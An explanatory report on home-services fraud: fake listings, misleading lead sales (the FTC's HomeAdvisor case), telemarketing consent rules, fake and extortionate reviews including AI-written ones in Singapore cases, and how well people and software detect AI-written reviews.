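### Have scammers started using AI?

There is little public evidence that fake local businesses have used AI to create their listings, photographs of invented jobs or the voices that answer the phone. The government's account of Premium Home Service does not mention AI. People answered the calls, and the faces on the fake reviewers' accounts allegedly came from real staff directories. One supposed customer had the face of a professor in North Carolina. Many of the reviews, which date from around January 2024, repeat phrases such as "highly skilled" across companies.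 Either a language model or a person using a template could have written them.

The closest documented case involves a different kind of fraud, phishing, in which criminals imitate trusted organisations to steal people's details. In June 2026 Google sued a Chinese group that allegedly sold phishing software. Law360's *Google Sues Phishing Ring Over Using AI To Build Scam Sites* reports that the software used Google's Gemini and other AI tools to build scam websites quickly, and that the sites defrauded more than 100,000 people. Law360's *Google Gets Judge To Block 'Outsider Enterprise' Phishing* reports that a New York judge later barred the group's members from using such tools for text message scams. A fake plumber's website is no harder to make than a fake bank's, so there is no technical barrier to using the same method in local service markets.

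The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that scammers aren't using AI, because lawsuits describe conduct from years earlier and customers can't easily tell whether a photograph of a new boiler is real. Investigators could match the professor's face to a real person, but they couldn't have done that with a generated face.

AI would help more with some steps than others. Hu's group already built its websites from a template, so generating them would save little. Answering the phone costs more, and a voice agent could take calls for thousands of invented firms around the clock, using the right name for each. Generated video might also replace the tool bench. But a person would still have to collect the postcard from the mailbox and drive to the customer's house.

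Google uses AI to look for fakes. Leader describes a model, trained with Gemini's help, that flags suspicious changes to a profile, such as a café that is suddenly relisted as a plumber. Huang and colleagues found fake locksmiths using the same tactic a decade earlier. The model had blocked thousands of edits in 2025 by April, a small number compared with the more than 70 million rule-breaking edits that Google blocked or removed in 2024.

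## How do lead sellers mislead tradespeople and homeowners?

Premium Home Service allegedly charged homeowners first and looked for a contractor afterwards. Most lead sellers instead charge the contractor and leave the homeowner to deal with whoever calls. This is legal, but the contractor usually pays before finding out whether the enquiry is any good, and the homeowner may not know who will receive it.

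### How an enquiry becomes a bill

Much of what is public about how leads are collected and sold comes from Lina Khan's *Opinion Following Order Denying Summary Decision*, written in 2022, when she chaired the FTC, during the agency's case against HomeAdvisor. Homeowners on HomeAdvisor's website gave their contact details and answered questions about the job, including whether they were "Ready to Hire" or only "Planning & Budgeting", how soon they wanted the work done, and whether they owned the home or had authority to change it. HomeAdvisor also took enquiries by phone and bought them from affiliates, outside websites with their own forms. It then sold the details to professionals whose profiles listed that kind of work in that area.

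HomeAdvisor's price for a lead depended on the job and the location, and averaged about $30 between July 2014 and September 2019. Firms paid for the chance to quote, whether or not they won the work. According to Near Media's *Details from the FTC's 'HomeAdvisor Cheated SMBs' Complaint*, the FTC alleged that firms could not preview a lead before receiving it. A dissatisfied firm could ask for a credit towards future leads, but HomeAdvisor did not generally give refunds.

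Selling one enquiry to several firms changes the arithmetic. Suppose a seller charges *p* per lead and sells each enquiry to *k* equally good firms, and a share *h* of homeowners hire one of them. Each firm then wins *h*/*k* of its leads, so the average cost of winning a job is

*p* ÷ (*h*/*k*) = *pk*/*h*

If a seller charges $30 a lead and sells each enquiry to three firms, and 60% of homeowners hire one of them, each firm wins an average of 20% of its leads and pays $150 per job. Adding a fourth firm earns the seller another $30 on the enquiry but raises each firm's cost per job to $200. The seller gains from adding firms until firms start to leave. Angi, HomeAdvisor's owner, now averages only about 1.4 leads per request, so this affects its customers less than the example suggests.

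### What an inflated win rate does

Imagine a handyman deciding whether to join HomeAdvisor on the terms in the FTC's complaint. Membership costs $288 a year, and 100 leads at $30 cost another $3,000. Suppose a typical job leaves $150 after materials and labour. The decision then depends on the win rate, which is the share of leads that turn into paid jobs:

| Win rate | Jobs won | Cost per job won | Gain or loss over the year |
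|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | $66 | +$4,212 |
| 25% | 25 | $132 | +$462 |
| 15% | 15 | $219 | −$1,038 |

The handyman breaks even if about 22% of leads become jobs. The FTC alleged that HomeAdvisor calculated the real rate as 15 to 25%, while its sales agents frequently quoted much higher rates. The 50% in the table is an illustration, because the public version of the complaint redacts the rates the agents quoted. A handyman who believed that figure would join without hesitation, while one who knew the real range would expect roughly even odds of a small profit or a loss.

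A firm can discover the mistake from its own results. With a true win rate of 20%, it can expect two jobs from its first ten leads. If the rate were really 50%, it would win two or fewer only about 5% of the time, so ten leads are enough to raise serious doubts. By then the firm has spent $588, including the membership fee.

Owners may also blame themselves. HomeAdvisor argued that success depends largely on the tradesperson's efforts to contact and follow up leads. This is partly true, since a plumber who calls back two days later will lose work. Khan answered that the argument was irrelevant in a case meant to stop deceptive claims. The FTC had to show that a claim was likely to mislead a reasonable buyer and mattered to the purchase, but not that anyone lost money because of it.

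### The HomeAdvisor case

The FTC issued its complaint by a 4–0 vote in March 2022, alleging misconduct since at least mid-2014. It made three sets of allegations.

The FTC's first set of allegations concerned the quality and source of leads. HomeAdvisor allegedly told tradespeople that its leads came from people who intended to hire soon, matched the firm's trade and area, and had knowingly asked HomeAdvisor for help. The FTC said that each of these claims was false for many leads. Some homeowners had ticked "Planning & Budgeting", and many leads came from affiliates rather than from HomeAdvisor's own site. The second set concerned the allegedly inflated win rates.

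The third was about mHelpDesk, software for scheduling appointments and taking payments. Agents allegedly offered the first month free with an annual membership, for a total of $347.98. That total included $287.99 for the membership and $59.99 for the "free" month. The software then renewed at $59.99 a month until the customer cancelled. Near Media reports that the combined charge appeared as a single line on receipts and card bills, which made the extra $59.99 hard to notice.

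Angi, replying to Near Media on HomeAdvisor's behalf, called the lawsuit "meritless" and said that fraud does not work as a business model because "if our pros don't win, we don't win." In the proceedings, HomeAdvisor said that tradespeople understood the industry and knew what phrases such as "project-ready" meant, and that a homeowner at the budgeting stage could still be ready to hire. It said that homeowners sometimes misjudged whether a leaking roof needed repair or replacement, and that it gave credits for mismatched leads. According to the company, its contracts required affiliates to tell homeowners where their requests would go. It also said that claims about win rates were neither common nor approved, and that the FTC's recorded sales calls were not a representative sample.

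The FTC's lawyers asked the commissioners to decide the case without a trial, and in August 2022 the commissioners refused on all three counts because too many facts were in dispute. Khan, however, considered the claims on HomeAdvisor's website stronger evidence than the phone calls. The site had described homeowners as "ready to hire", and she wrote that a single statement on a web page can be enough to break the law.

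HomeAdvisor settled before trial, so no judge ruled on whether the allegations were true. The FTC writes on its case page, *In the Matter of HomeAdvisor, Inc*, that the company had to pay for using deceptive tactics, but its announcement of the final order uses the more accurate phrase "settling allegations".

The commissioners proposed the order in January 2023 and approved it in April. Its terms, as set out in the FTC's *HomeAdvisor, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2023), forbid HomeAdvisor to misrepresent:

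- whether the people behind its leads intend to hire soon
- whether leads will match a firm's chosen work and area
- whether homeowners sent their request directly to HomeAdvisor
- whether a product is free

HomeAdvisor may quote a win rate only if the claim is not misleading and it already holds the data to support it. The order lasts 20 years, and when it was proposed, the FTC put the penalty for each violation at up to $50,120. But HomeAdvisor may still buy leads from affiliates, sell one enquiry to several firms and charge for leads from homeowners who are only budgeting, provided it describes those leads truthfully.

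HomeAdvisor agreed to pay up to $7.2 million, but much less seems to have reached tradespeople. The FTC sent 110,372 cheques, worth more than $3 million in total or about $27 each, to firms affected by HomeAdvisor's claims about leads. Honaker (2024) gives the total as nearly $1.8 million, perhaps because many recipients never cashed their cheques. The FTC also sent claim forms to 91,273 firms that had paid for mHelpDesk. About one in five got money back, in 18,848 payments totalling just over $1.1 million.

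The order capped compensation for misleading claims about leads at $30 per firm, the average price of one lead. The handyman with a 15% win rate lost over $1,000 in a year.

Private lawsuits have not filled the gap so far. Tradespeople have been suing HomeAdvisor in Colorado since 2016, and Midpage's *Airquip, Inc. v. HomeAdvisor, Inc* (2025) summarises the latest ruling. The judge had refused to let them bring their deception claims as a class action, mainly because the law differs too much between states, and in March 2025 refused a narrower version. This matters because hardly anyone will hire a lawyer alone over a loss of a few hundred dollars. Classes for a separate misappropriation claim survive.

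In a similar case in January 2025, the FTC and New York's attorney general accused Handy, another Angi brand, of exaggerating what workers on its platform could earn and failing to disclose fees and fines clearly. The FTC has since sent 62,893 cheques totalling more than $2.7 million.

### What happened when homeowners had to choose

The best evidence about the quality of affiliate leads comes from Angi. Until 2025, it automatically matched some homeowners with firms they had not picked. In *A Note from Angi CEO Jeff Kip*, Kip promised tradespeople that they would receive a lead only if the homeowner had chosen them specifically and agreed to be contacted by them. Firms could opt out by taking a separate product. The change took effect on January 13, 2025. According to an *Earnings call transcript* (2025), automatic matches fell from about 40% of Angi's leads a year earlier to essentially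 none.

Angi (2025) told investors that requests from affiliate sites had fallen by 33% and the leads sold from them by 57%. Only about half of the homeowners arriving from those sites chose a firm, whereas before January Angi had matched all such homeowners with professionals, who then paid for the lead. The figures suggest that many affiliate leads were weak, although they date from years after the conduct in the FTC's complaint, and some homeowners who chose nobody may have been serious customers who disliked the options or the extra step.

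IAC, then Angi's parent company, reported that professionals' win rates were more than 60% higher when the homeowner had chosen them. The professionals supplied the figures themselves, and choosing may not cause the improvement, because keener homeowners are probably more willing to choose. A higher win rate benefits a tradesperson paying for leads whatever its cause. If the handyman's win rate rose from 15% to 24% at the same price, the $1,038 loss would become a gain of $312.

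The episode also gives some support to Angi's argument that it can't prosper unless its professionals do. The company gave up more than half of its affiliate leads, and IAC calls the win rate the main factor in whether professionals stay. But HomeAdvisor had sold leads for two decades by then, so the incentive evidently works slowly.

### What homeowners agree to

A homeowner who fills in a form may think they are writing to a local plumber or asking a neutral site to compare quotes. Some sites that pose as local firms belong to the fake-listing schemes that the lawsuits attribute to Hu and Premium Home Service. Affiliate sites are a milder case. The FTC alleged that many HomeAdvisor leads concerned people who had not knowingly sought its help, so a homeowner could get a call from a roofer who had bought their details from a company they had never knowingly contacted. Near Media points out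 in *HomeAdvisor Cheated SMBs for Years* that the buyer of such a lead also has trouble knowing where it came from.

The National Consumer Law Center's *11th Circuit Order Vacates One-to-One Consent Rule* describes how lead generators sell people's "consents" to other companies, which resell them, and how the homeowner can then get a flood of calls, often about products unrelated to the original enquiry.

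The main American law on this is the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. Under Federal Communications Commission (FCC) rules, marketers generally need a person's written consent, which can be an electronic signature, before they call with an automatic dialling system or an artificial or prerecorded voice. Morrison Foerster's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates FCC’s TCPA One-to-One Consent Rule* explains that the FCC saw a loophole in the definition of consent, which did not limit how many businesses could rely on one consent. A comparison site could therefore treat one ticked box as permission for a whole list of companies to call.

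In 2023 the FCC adopted a rule that required separate consent for each seller. An insurance marketing group sued, and a federal appeals court in Atlanta struck down the rule on January 24, 2025, just before it was due to take effect. The court held that the rule conflicted with the ordinary meaning of "prior express consent" in the statute, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurance Group Touts Major Victory Over FCC Rule* (2025). The FCC restored its old definition of consent in *Delete, Delete, Delete* (2025).

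Tradespeople probably lost out too, because they also get these calls. Four small business owners asked the court for permission to defend the rule, according to Public Justice's *Insurance Marketing Coalition LTD v. the Federal Communications Commission*. Insurance Journal reports that small firms were afraid to ignore unwanted calls in case a client was on the line. Plumbers, too, can hardly ignore calls from unknown numbers.

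The ruling left some protection in place. The National Consumer Law Center says that the FTC's separate telemarketing rule has consistent requirements. Angi also kept its new system after the ruling meant the FCC's rule no longer required it, presumably because the leads were better.

A second ruling, in a pest-control case, weakened the consent rules further. Radley Bradford had signed up for a plan with a Texas company, Sovereign Pest Control, and later sued over its prerecorded calls. On February 25, 2026, another federal appeals court held that the FCC had no authority to require written consent for such calls, so spoken consent is enough (Maatman, Riley and Garippo, 2026, *The Fifth Circuit Green Lights Oral Consent Under The TCPA*). The decision covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2026, *Fifth Circuit Holds TCPA Does Not Require Prior Express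 Written Consent*). Spoken consent is harder to check than a signed form, especially after the lead has been sold several times.

Companies can still pay heavily for breaking the remaining rules. LendingTree, which owns the insurance lead seller QuoteWizard, finished paying a $19 million class-action settlement under the 1991 Act in 2026 and was soon sued again, according to WSOC-TV's *LendingTree settles one suit, gets hit with another* (2026). No home-services lead seller seems to have paid a comparable sum over consent in these years.

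### Fabricated enquiries and automated calls

An affiliate paid for each enquiry has an incentive to invent some. The FTC's lawyers cited HomeAdvisor leads with plainly fake information, and the company replied that no filter is foolproof and that firms could claim credits. If a share *b* of leads is fake and the firm gets no credit for them, its cost per job rises from *p* / *w* to *p* / (*w*(1 − *b*)), where *p* is the price per lead and *w* is the win rate on genuine leads. At $30 a lead and a 20% win rate, a firm pays $150 per job with no fakes and $200 if a quarter of its leads are fake.

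Plumbers can easily dispute a lead with a disconnected number or a joke name. Generative AI could write a believable account of a leaking shower, and a voice agent could take the plumber's call, discuss the job, ask for a quote and never respond again. If genuine leads fail 75 to 85% of the time, as HomeAdvisor's own figures allegedly showed, a good fake looks like a homeowner who hired somebody else, and the plumber has no grounds for a credit. The seller could spot fakes more easily by comparing win rates across affiliates, but it has already been paid. Requiring homeowners to choose a firm would stop only the crudest fakes, since software can also make that choice.

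There do not seem to be any documented cases of AI-fabricated enquiries in home services yet. The fake leads in the HomeAdvisor case date from before generative AI tools were common.

Alston & Bird's *Class Action & MDL Roundup* (2026) notes a rise in lawsuits over AI voice agents and AI call monitoring, though not specifically in home services. A plumber who dials a lead by hand does not need the written consent described above, but an AI agent that calls every new lead within seconds uses an artificial voice, so the plumber has to rely on whatever consent the lead seller collected. If that consent is defective, the plumber could be sued.

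A third possibility is that lead sellers mass-produce local pages. A language model could write a different page for every town at almost no cost, without the repeated text that reveals a template. Near Media argues that national lead sellers struggle outside their main cities because enquiries there are few and of poor quality. The pages might bring in more enquiries from small towns, but they would not increase the number of plumbers available to answer them.

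## What does generative AI change about producing fake reviews?

AI-written fake reviews, unlike AI-fabricated enquiries, have already come to regulators' attention. Since 2025, Singapore's Competition and Consumer Commission has acted in two cases, against a car detailer and a review broker with about 100 clients. In both, a language model wrote the text and people did the rest.

### What one posted review costs

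Text is only part of a fake review. Somebody has to post it from an account that the platform accepts, and since platforms remove some fakes, the seller also has to post replacements. Write *x* for the cost of the text, *a* for the account, *l* for the labour of posting and *d* for the share of reviews that the platform removes. Each review survives with probability 1 − *d*, so a seller must post 1/(1 − *d*) reviews on average to end up with one that stays. The cost of a surviving review is

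(*x* + *a* + *l*) / (1 − *d*)

AI has pushed *x*, the cost of writing a review, close to zero. Model companies charge by the token, which is a word or part of one. A 100-word review and the instructions for writing it might take 500 tokens, which would cost one US cent at an illustrative price of $20 per million tokens. A business that needs only a dozen reviews can use a free chatbot.

A posted review costs far more than its text. The headline price in CNA's *Sold for S$5 per post* (2026) is S$5, a little under US$4, while Rahman's *Inside Singapore's fake review trade* (2026) mentions listings at S$1 to S$2 a review. A seller using a Pakistani phone number quoted US$100 for 20 reviews, or US$5 each, according to The Star's *Small businesses face a new threat*, a New York Times report from 2025. At a cent each, text for the 14,000 reviews alleged in the Hu case would cost about US$140, but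 buying the posted reviews at Singapore prices would cost S$14,000 to S$70,000.

The account's share of a fake review's cost is harder to estimate because a seller can post many reviews from one account. But reuse leaves an unusual history. Kay Dean, a former US federal criminal investigator who runs the watchdog Fake Review Watch, found that one account had posted fake negative reviews of a Los Angeles contractor and more than 30 other businesses, including a drywall company in Washington State and a locksmith in Switzerland. Few customers would hire both, and better-written reviews would not make that history less unusual.

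To illustrate how much AI saves, suppose a seller of fake reviews used to pay S$0.50 for the text of each review and S$1.50 for the account and the posting. These figures are invented, and S$0.50 probably overstates the saving, since some sellers charge only S$1 for the text, account and posting together.

| | Text | Account and posting | Share removed | Cost per surviving review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
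| A person writes | S$0.50 | S$1.50 | 50% | S$4.00 |
| AI writes | S$0.01 | S$1.50 | 50% | S$3.02 |
| AI writes and the platform removes fewer | S$0.01 | S$1.50 | 30% | S$2.16 |

Cheaper text cuts the seller's cost by about a quarter, because text originally made up roughly that share. The percentage saved doesn't depend on how many reviews are removed, since replacement reviews need text too. If AI also made the reviews harder to detect, the seller would save nearly as much again, but there is no good public evidence on whether it does.

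The saving would hardly matter to buyers of fake reviews. At S$5 each, the 14 fakes that would take the ten-review plumber from 3.8 to 4.5 stars cost S$70. A quarter off would save S$17.50, while the higher rating might bring in $10,000 or more a year. Fake reviews were already so cheap that price can't have been what stopped most honest firms from buying them.

These market prices all date from 2025 and 2026, so AI may already have lowered them. But the trade in fake reviews is much older than generative AI. *The Internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?* (2024), an Associated Press report published by The Star, describes brokers and businesses trading fake reviews in private social media groups long before a detection company began seeing AI-written ones in large numbers in mid-2023.

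### A car detailer that wrote its own

Lambency Detailing, a Singapore firm that cleans and polishes cars, produced fake reviews without a broker. According to *Action Taken Against Lambency Detailing for AI-Generated Fake Reviews on Sgcarmart.com* (2025), a release by the regulator, CCCS, the firm admitted to posting fake five-star reviews for two years on its page at Sgcarmart, a website for buying and selling cars. It used real customers' names, vehicle registration numbers and car photographs without asking them, and had ChatGPT write each review to match the service the customer had received.

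Sgcarmart provided a QR code that let people leave a review without an account with Sgcarmart, Facebook or Google, so in the formula *a* was zero and *l* was a few minutes of somebody's working day. The Business Times' *CCCS takes action against car groomer Lambency Detailing* reports that Lambency said employees wrote the reviews "without proper disclosure". Disclosure probably would not have helped, since the customers had not written the reviews.

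The commission opened an investigation in January 2025 after a customer found a review under her name and complained. It confirmed with seven other customers that the firm had done the same to them. It also examined the page with software and found that suspicious five-star reviews had appeared in bulk on certain dates.

Lambency's owner, Quantum Globe, promised the commission that it would:

- stop posting fake reviews
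- remove any confirmed fakes within eight working days, including seven that the commission had already identified
- notify the customers whose details it had used between October 2024 and January 2025
- run a channel for six months through which customers could report other fakes
- publish notices about the fake reviews for six months on Sgcarmart and wherever else it marketed the brand

The firm's director also gave a personal undertaking not to engage in unfair practices. The commission's list of remedies does not include a fine.

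ChatGPT probably saved Lambency's staff some time writing, but the scheme would have worked without it. A furniture seller, Loft Home Furnishing, had done much the same between November 2022 and August 2023, with no reported use of AI. Mothership's *Loft Home Furnishing caught putting fake 5-star reviews on website, gets warning* (2024) describes reviews on the seller's own website that carried the initials of seven customers and photographs of the furniture in their homes, without the customers' knowledge. The most convincing part of both frauds was the evidence of a real job, which only the business had. That evidence also exposed them, because real customers can complain. A firm that used invented people and generated photographs would avoid that risk, so generated images may cause investigators more trouble than generated text.

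Sgcarmart told the commission that it was considering confirming reviews by text message or email. This would have made the fraud harder, since Lambency might know a customer's number but would not have the customer's phone. The firm would have had to find a different phone for each review or let a real customer receive a request to confirm a review they never wrote. Either way, the extra difficulty would be in setting up accounts and posting reviews, which AI-written text doesn't make easier.

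### A broker who still had to pay people

Julian Tung Yan Kai ran a much bigger operation as the sole director of Reputifly, a digital marketing company whose two websites, BuyReviewSG and GetReviewSG, supplied fake reviews to about 100 businesses. The commission announced the case on September 30, 2026 and called it its largest fake review investigation by number of businesses. The Business Times' *45 businesses, fake review provider taken to task over fabricated online reviews* (2026) reports that Tung began in or before 2023 and that the reviews went to Google, Facebook, Tripadvisor, Carousell, Yelp and Trustpilot.

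Clients bought packages of reviews, which Tung's service posted at intervals. AsiaOne's *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram reviewers* (2026) reports that a package cost S$139 to S$219. The service included a dashboard where clients could manage their ratings and a rating calculator, which presumably did much the same calculation as the earlier formula for *f*.

Tung used AI to write the reviews, with local details and deliberate flaws to make them look human. He then recruited people through the messaging app Telegram and paid them to post the text. He would probably not have paid them if he could have posted everything himself. The text cost next to nothing, so his main expense was probably the people, whose accounts and identities he needed to get the reviews onto the platforms.

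Tung's service replaced reviews that platforms removed, but capped the replacements at 30%, presumably of the number bought. If so, a client who bought ten reviews could get at most three replacements. If platforms removed half of everything he posted, including the replacements, the client would end up with six or seven reviews. Tung would have had to post about 20 for the client to keep ten, but the cap limited him to 13, so the client would bear the rest of the loss.

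In the first phase of the case, the commission dealt with Tung and 47 of his clients. Of the clients, 45 admitted buying fake reviews. They agreed to stop, to remove the fakes, and to publish an apology for six months on their websites, on social media and at their premises. Customers of a restaurant or hairdresser will see a notice by the door, but this remedy would be weaker against a plumber, whose customers never visit. The other two clients refused to give undertakings on the commission's terms, and the commission is still investigating them.

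Tung admitted aiding and abetting the unfair practices. He promised to stop and to keep an apology on Reputifly's website for six months, and volunteered to donate his proceeds from the fake reviews to charity. The second phase covers his remaining clients and other businesses that may have bought fake reviews. The commission has also invited other sellers and buyers to come forward, and says it will look favourably on those who do so before it starts investigating them.

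Businesses also needed the platforms' cooperation to remove the fake reviews. Harmony Funeral Care, one of the businesses that apologised, said that four fake five-star reviews were still visible on September 30 although it had reported them, according to AsiaOne's *Businesses apologise after consumer watchdog uncovers fake review operation* (2026). It may have reported them only shortly before that date. It had also posted public replies saying that the reviews did not reflect genuine customer experiences.

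The other buyers named in the press include a restaurant, a hairdresser and a hamper shop. A day before the commission's announcement, CNA reported finding six businesses, including a law firm, a funeral home and a private investigator, that used two fake review suppliers. Rahman also lists doctors and tuition agencies. Like plumbing, many of these services are credence goods.

The two Singapore cases also differ in how much a regulator can learn from catching one offender. The investigation of Tung, a broker, led the commission to dozens of client businesses, while the Lambency investigation led it to no other business. If AI leads more owners to write their own fakes, regulators will find fewer brokers' client lists and depend more on customers who happen to notice their own names on fake reviews.

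### What better text is good for

A fake review can raise a business's average rating and persuade people who read it. Generative AI doesn't help with the average, because a five-star rating with no comment raises it as much as one with a well-written comment. AI-written text helps the person faking the review only if a person or a piece of software reads it.

The most obvious benefit of generative AI to someone faking reviews is varied wording, since repeated phrases like those in Premium Home Service's reviews can reveal a common source. A person writing hundreds of reviews eventually repeats phrases, and a template reuses them by design. A language model can word each review differently, although its output has patterns of its own that text detectors try to identify. Varied wording also would not have hidden the dates on which Lambency's reviews arrived.

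Specific detail may matter more, because readers like it. *Fake doctor reviews trusted more than real ones, SFU study finds* (SFU News, 2026) reports that people often rate fake reviews of clinicians as more trustworthy and helpful than genuine ones. The fakes contained richer personal health details, which real patients are reluctant to share in public. The finding is not specifically about AI, but a language model can invent this kind of detail instantly. The gap is probably smaller for plumbers, since few customers mind describing a leaking tap in public. But genuine customers tend to be brief, and "Great job, thanks" will look sparse beside a paragraph naming the street, the weather and the part that failed.

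Language models also let sellers of fake reviews write fluently in languages they may not know well. A seller in Bangladesh or Vietnam no longer needs good English to praise a plumber in California, and could offer reviews in all four of Singapore's official languages. It is reasonable to guess that sellers use the tools this way, but public cases don't show how much.

Owners who would never have approached a review broker may gain the most from generative AI. Asking friends to write reviews is a nuisance, because most will put it off and some will write something useless. An owner can now generate a review for each friend to paste in, which removes most of the effort and perhaps some of the embarrassment. Each review still needs a friend with an account, so the change probably matters most to firms with few reviews.

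### Paying to make bad reviews go away

Negative reviews are also bought and sold, and contractors and movers have been among the victims. In June 2025 Natalia Piper, who runs a general contracting business in Los Angeles, received a WhatsApp message from a Pakistani number saying that someone had ordered 20 negative reviews of her firm. She had already paid US$150 to a person with a Bangladeshi number to remove earlier ones. She paid the new sender US$100, but weeks later ten more negative reviews appeared. She refused to pay again and reported them to Google, which eventually took them down.

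Piper said that her rating had fallen from 5.0 to 3.6 in the meantime. By the earlier formula for one-star reviews, a fall of that size takes about 0.54 fakes for each genuine review, so if 20 one-star reviews caused it, she had about 37 genuine ones after eight years of building a reputation. By contrast, when attackers targeted Gain City, a Singapore chain of appliance shops, in June 2026, the ratings of some showrooms fell only from 5 to 4.9 (Chen, 2026, *Gain City flooded with negative 1-star Google reviews over 2 weeks*).

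Nick Betourney, who runs a moving company in Lawrenceville, Georgia, got a similar message on August 11, 2025, about 20 one-star reviews. Google soon removed the fakes he reported, but five more appeared the next day. Betourney thinks the scammers choose small service businesses because these get fewer reviews than a restaurant or a Walmart. Dean has identified more than 150 businesses targeted by such reviews around the world.

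The sender of Betourney's message denied extortion and told the New York Times that he wrote reviews to order. He said that unnamed clients commission the negative reviews, and that he contacts the businesses first in case they would rather pay. If that is true, some of his clients are probably competitors. The story might equally be a sales technique, since an owner who suspects a local competitor has more reason to pay quickly than one who thinks they were picked at random from Google Maps. The owner has no way to tell which is true. Dean found the same accounts attacking firms in unrelated places, which points towards extortion, as no rival would have a grudge against both a drywall company in Washington State and a Swiss locksmith.

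Removing a fake review after a few days does less to stop extortion than to stop paid praise, because someone who buys praise wants it to stay up for months, while an extortionist needs a bad review to last only until the owner panics. Piper said that customers stopped calling while the fakes were up. The attacker can collect money during those days and post another review once the platform removes the first. Paying does not reliably end the extortion either, as Piper found when the demands came back.

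The New York Times reports that AI tools have "helped supercharge" such fraud in general, but does not show that the attackers used them against Piper or Betourney. The reviews of Betourney's firm were elaborate. One described movers deliberately smashing a customer's box on the ground in front of them. Either a language model or a person could have written that.

The more recent attacks in Singapore needed no writing. Mothership's *Multiple Gain City outlets hit with fake 1-star reviews* (2026) reports that Gain City received one-star ratings without comments after strangers approached its staff and offered to remove negative reviews. Sommar Beauty Spa, a local chain, had the same experience days earlier, according to Mothership's *S'pore beauty chain hit by chain of dubious 1-star Google reviews* (2026). Most of its bad ratings had no text either, and it could not match the reviewers to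 its customer records. A bare rating may even suit the attacker better, because the mover can check an invented story about a smashed box against the day's jobs but has no claim to disprove when a one-star rating comes without a comment.

AI could help extortionists more in their conversations with victims. Somebody has to message each owner, answer questions and haggle over the price, and a chatbot could do that with thousands of businesses at once. There seems to be no public case of this yet. Piper took her mobile number off her business pages so that new scammers could not reach her on WhatsApp. This crude defence would be harder for a locksmith who relies on phone calls for work.

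### The trade around the text

*Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026) describes a trade in fake reviews that operates openly. The study was published by the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power. Sellers and business owners recruit reviewers on platforms such as Facebook by offering free products or commissions, and specialised websites coordinate individuals or bots. Osborne attributes the trade's persistence partly to brokers getting better at avoiding detection and partly to gaps in how platforms enforce their own rules.

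Osborne's proposals focus on the channels the trade uses to recruit people and publish reviews. She wants regulators to make the sites that host reviews penalise offenders more harshly, by suspending them, ranking them lower in search results and warning consumers. Social media companies would have to block more of the search terms that buyers and sellers use to find each other and check their advertisers more carefully. She also wants platforms to try other review systems that would weaken the incentive to cheat. She expects little from campaigns to educate consumers, which fits the evidence that people are poor at telling real reviews from fake ones.

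She also points out that honest firms that lose customers to competitors who cheat, and have no recourse, are tempted to buy fake reviews themselves. AI could easily make this worse, because an owner who once had to find a broker can now start with a chatbot.

A Toronto case from July 2026 suggests that cheats often don't need good text. Fake reviews of a local window company appeared under the names of Bruce Springsteen, Tom Hanks, Madonna, Al Pacino and Lauren Bacall, who died in 2014. *Did these high-profile Hollywood celebrities really provide online reviews* (Foran, 2026) reports that after a journalist contacted Google, it removed the reviews and suspended reviewing on the profiles that broke its rules. There is no sign that AI was used. Whoever posted the reviews had accounts that could publish on Google, and that was enough to get them past its checks, even under a dead actor's name.

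The window company said that it had never "instructed, authorized, or knowingly engaged" anyone to post fake reviews or create fake listings. That may be true, since a marketing agency could buy reviews without telling its client, and anyone with an account can post praise of a business. Five-star reviews on a profile are weak evidence that the business owner bought them. In Singapore the commission had better evidence, because Lambency and 45 of Tung's clients confessed.

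## Can AI-written reviews be recognised, and how many are there?

Readers can rarely tell whether a language model wrote a short review. Software can now detect AI writing very well in long texts, but most customer reviews are short. If AI-written reviews are rare, even a detector that is wrong only a few per cent of the time can badly miscount them, and the published figures for plumbers and cleaners come from such detectors.

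### What readers can tell

Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, tested whether readers could tell real Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products from AI-written ones. They first found that real reviews averaged 30 words and that more than half contained a misspelling. They then told ChatGPT's o1 model to copy those habits, with a casual tone, varied lengths and about five mistakes for every ten reviews. The test set mixed 25 of the model's reviews with 25 real ones.

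The 288 participants were British adults whose age, sex and ethnicity roughly matched the population's. Each judged all 50 reviews, one at a time, knowing that some were written by AI. They were right 50.8% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They correctly identified 35.8% of the AI-written reviews, but also mistook 34.2% of the real ones for fakes. Their average confidence was 67%, and the more confident participants did no better than the rest.

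The participants distrusted reviews with high ratings. They caught more of the fakes among them but also rejected more of the real ones. They were more likely to miss fake complaints, which is a problem for the movers and contractors whom extortionists target with one-star reviews.

The test used only fifty reviews from one model, but other experiments had similar results. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises six experiments in which 4,600 people tried to recognise AI-written self-descriptions and were right 50 to 52% of the time. In another study, training raised accuracy to only about 55%. However, people who use language models every day for their own writing recognise AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy. Familiarity with language models made no difference in Meng's sample, perhaps because a few dozen words about a kitchen gadget contain few clues even for an expert.

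### What software can tell

Meng and colleagues also gave the 50 reviews to seven leading language models of early 2025, three times each. The models' accuracy ranged from 36% to 50%, and most of them classified nearly all the reviews as real. The o1 model recognised its own reviews in one of 75 attempts.

Newer models are far better at recognising AI writing, at least in longer texts. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, gave 72 models the same simple instruction to judge whether a human or an AI wrote a document. On a sample of 860 documents, accuracy rose from 55% for GPT-4o, one of Meng's seven models, to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. In a larger test, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. But these texts were mostly essays, news, fiction and academic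 writing, and averaged 751 words. The average Trustpilot review has 33 words, according to Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*.

Short texts are harder for a statistical reason. Many detectors score each token by how predictable a language model finds it, average the scores and flag the text if the average passes a threshold. An average over few tokens varies more, so more human texts cross the threshold by chance. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, worked out by how much. Suppose a threshold wrongly flags a small share of human texts that are *n*₀ tokens long. For human texts of *n* tokens, the false positive rate becomes

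1 − Φ(*z*√(*n*/*n*₀))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *z* is how many standard deviations the threshold lies above the average human score at the original length. A rate of 1% at 200 tokens means *z* = 2.33. The rate then rises to 5% at 100 tokens and 12% at 50, which is roughly the length of a Trustpilot review.

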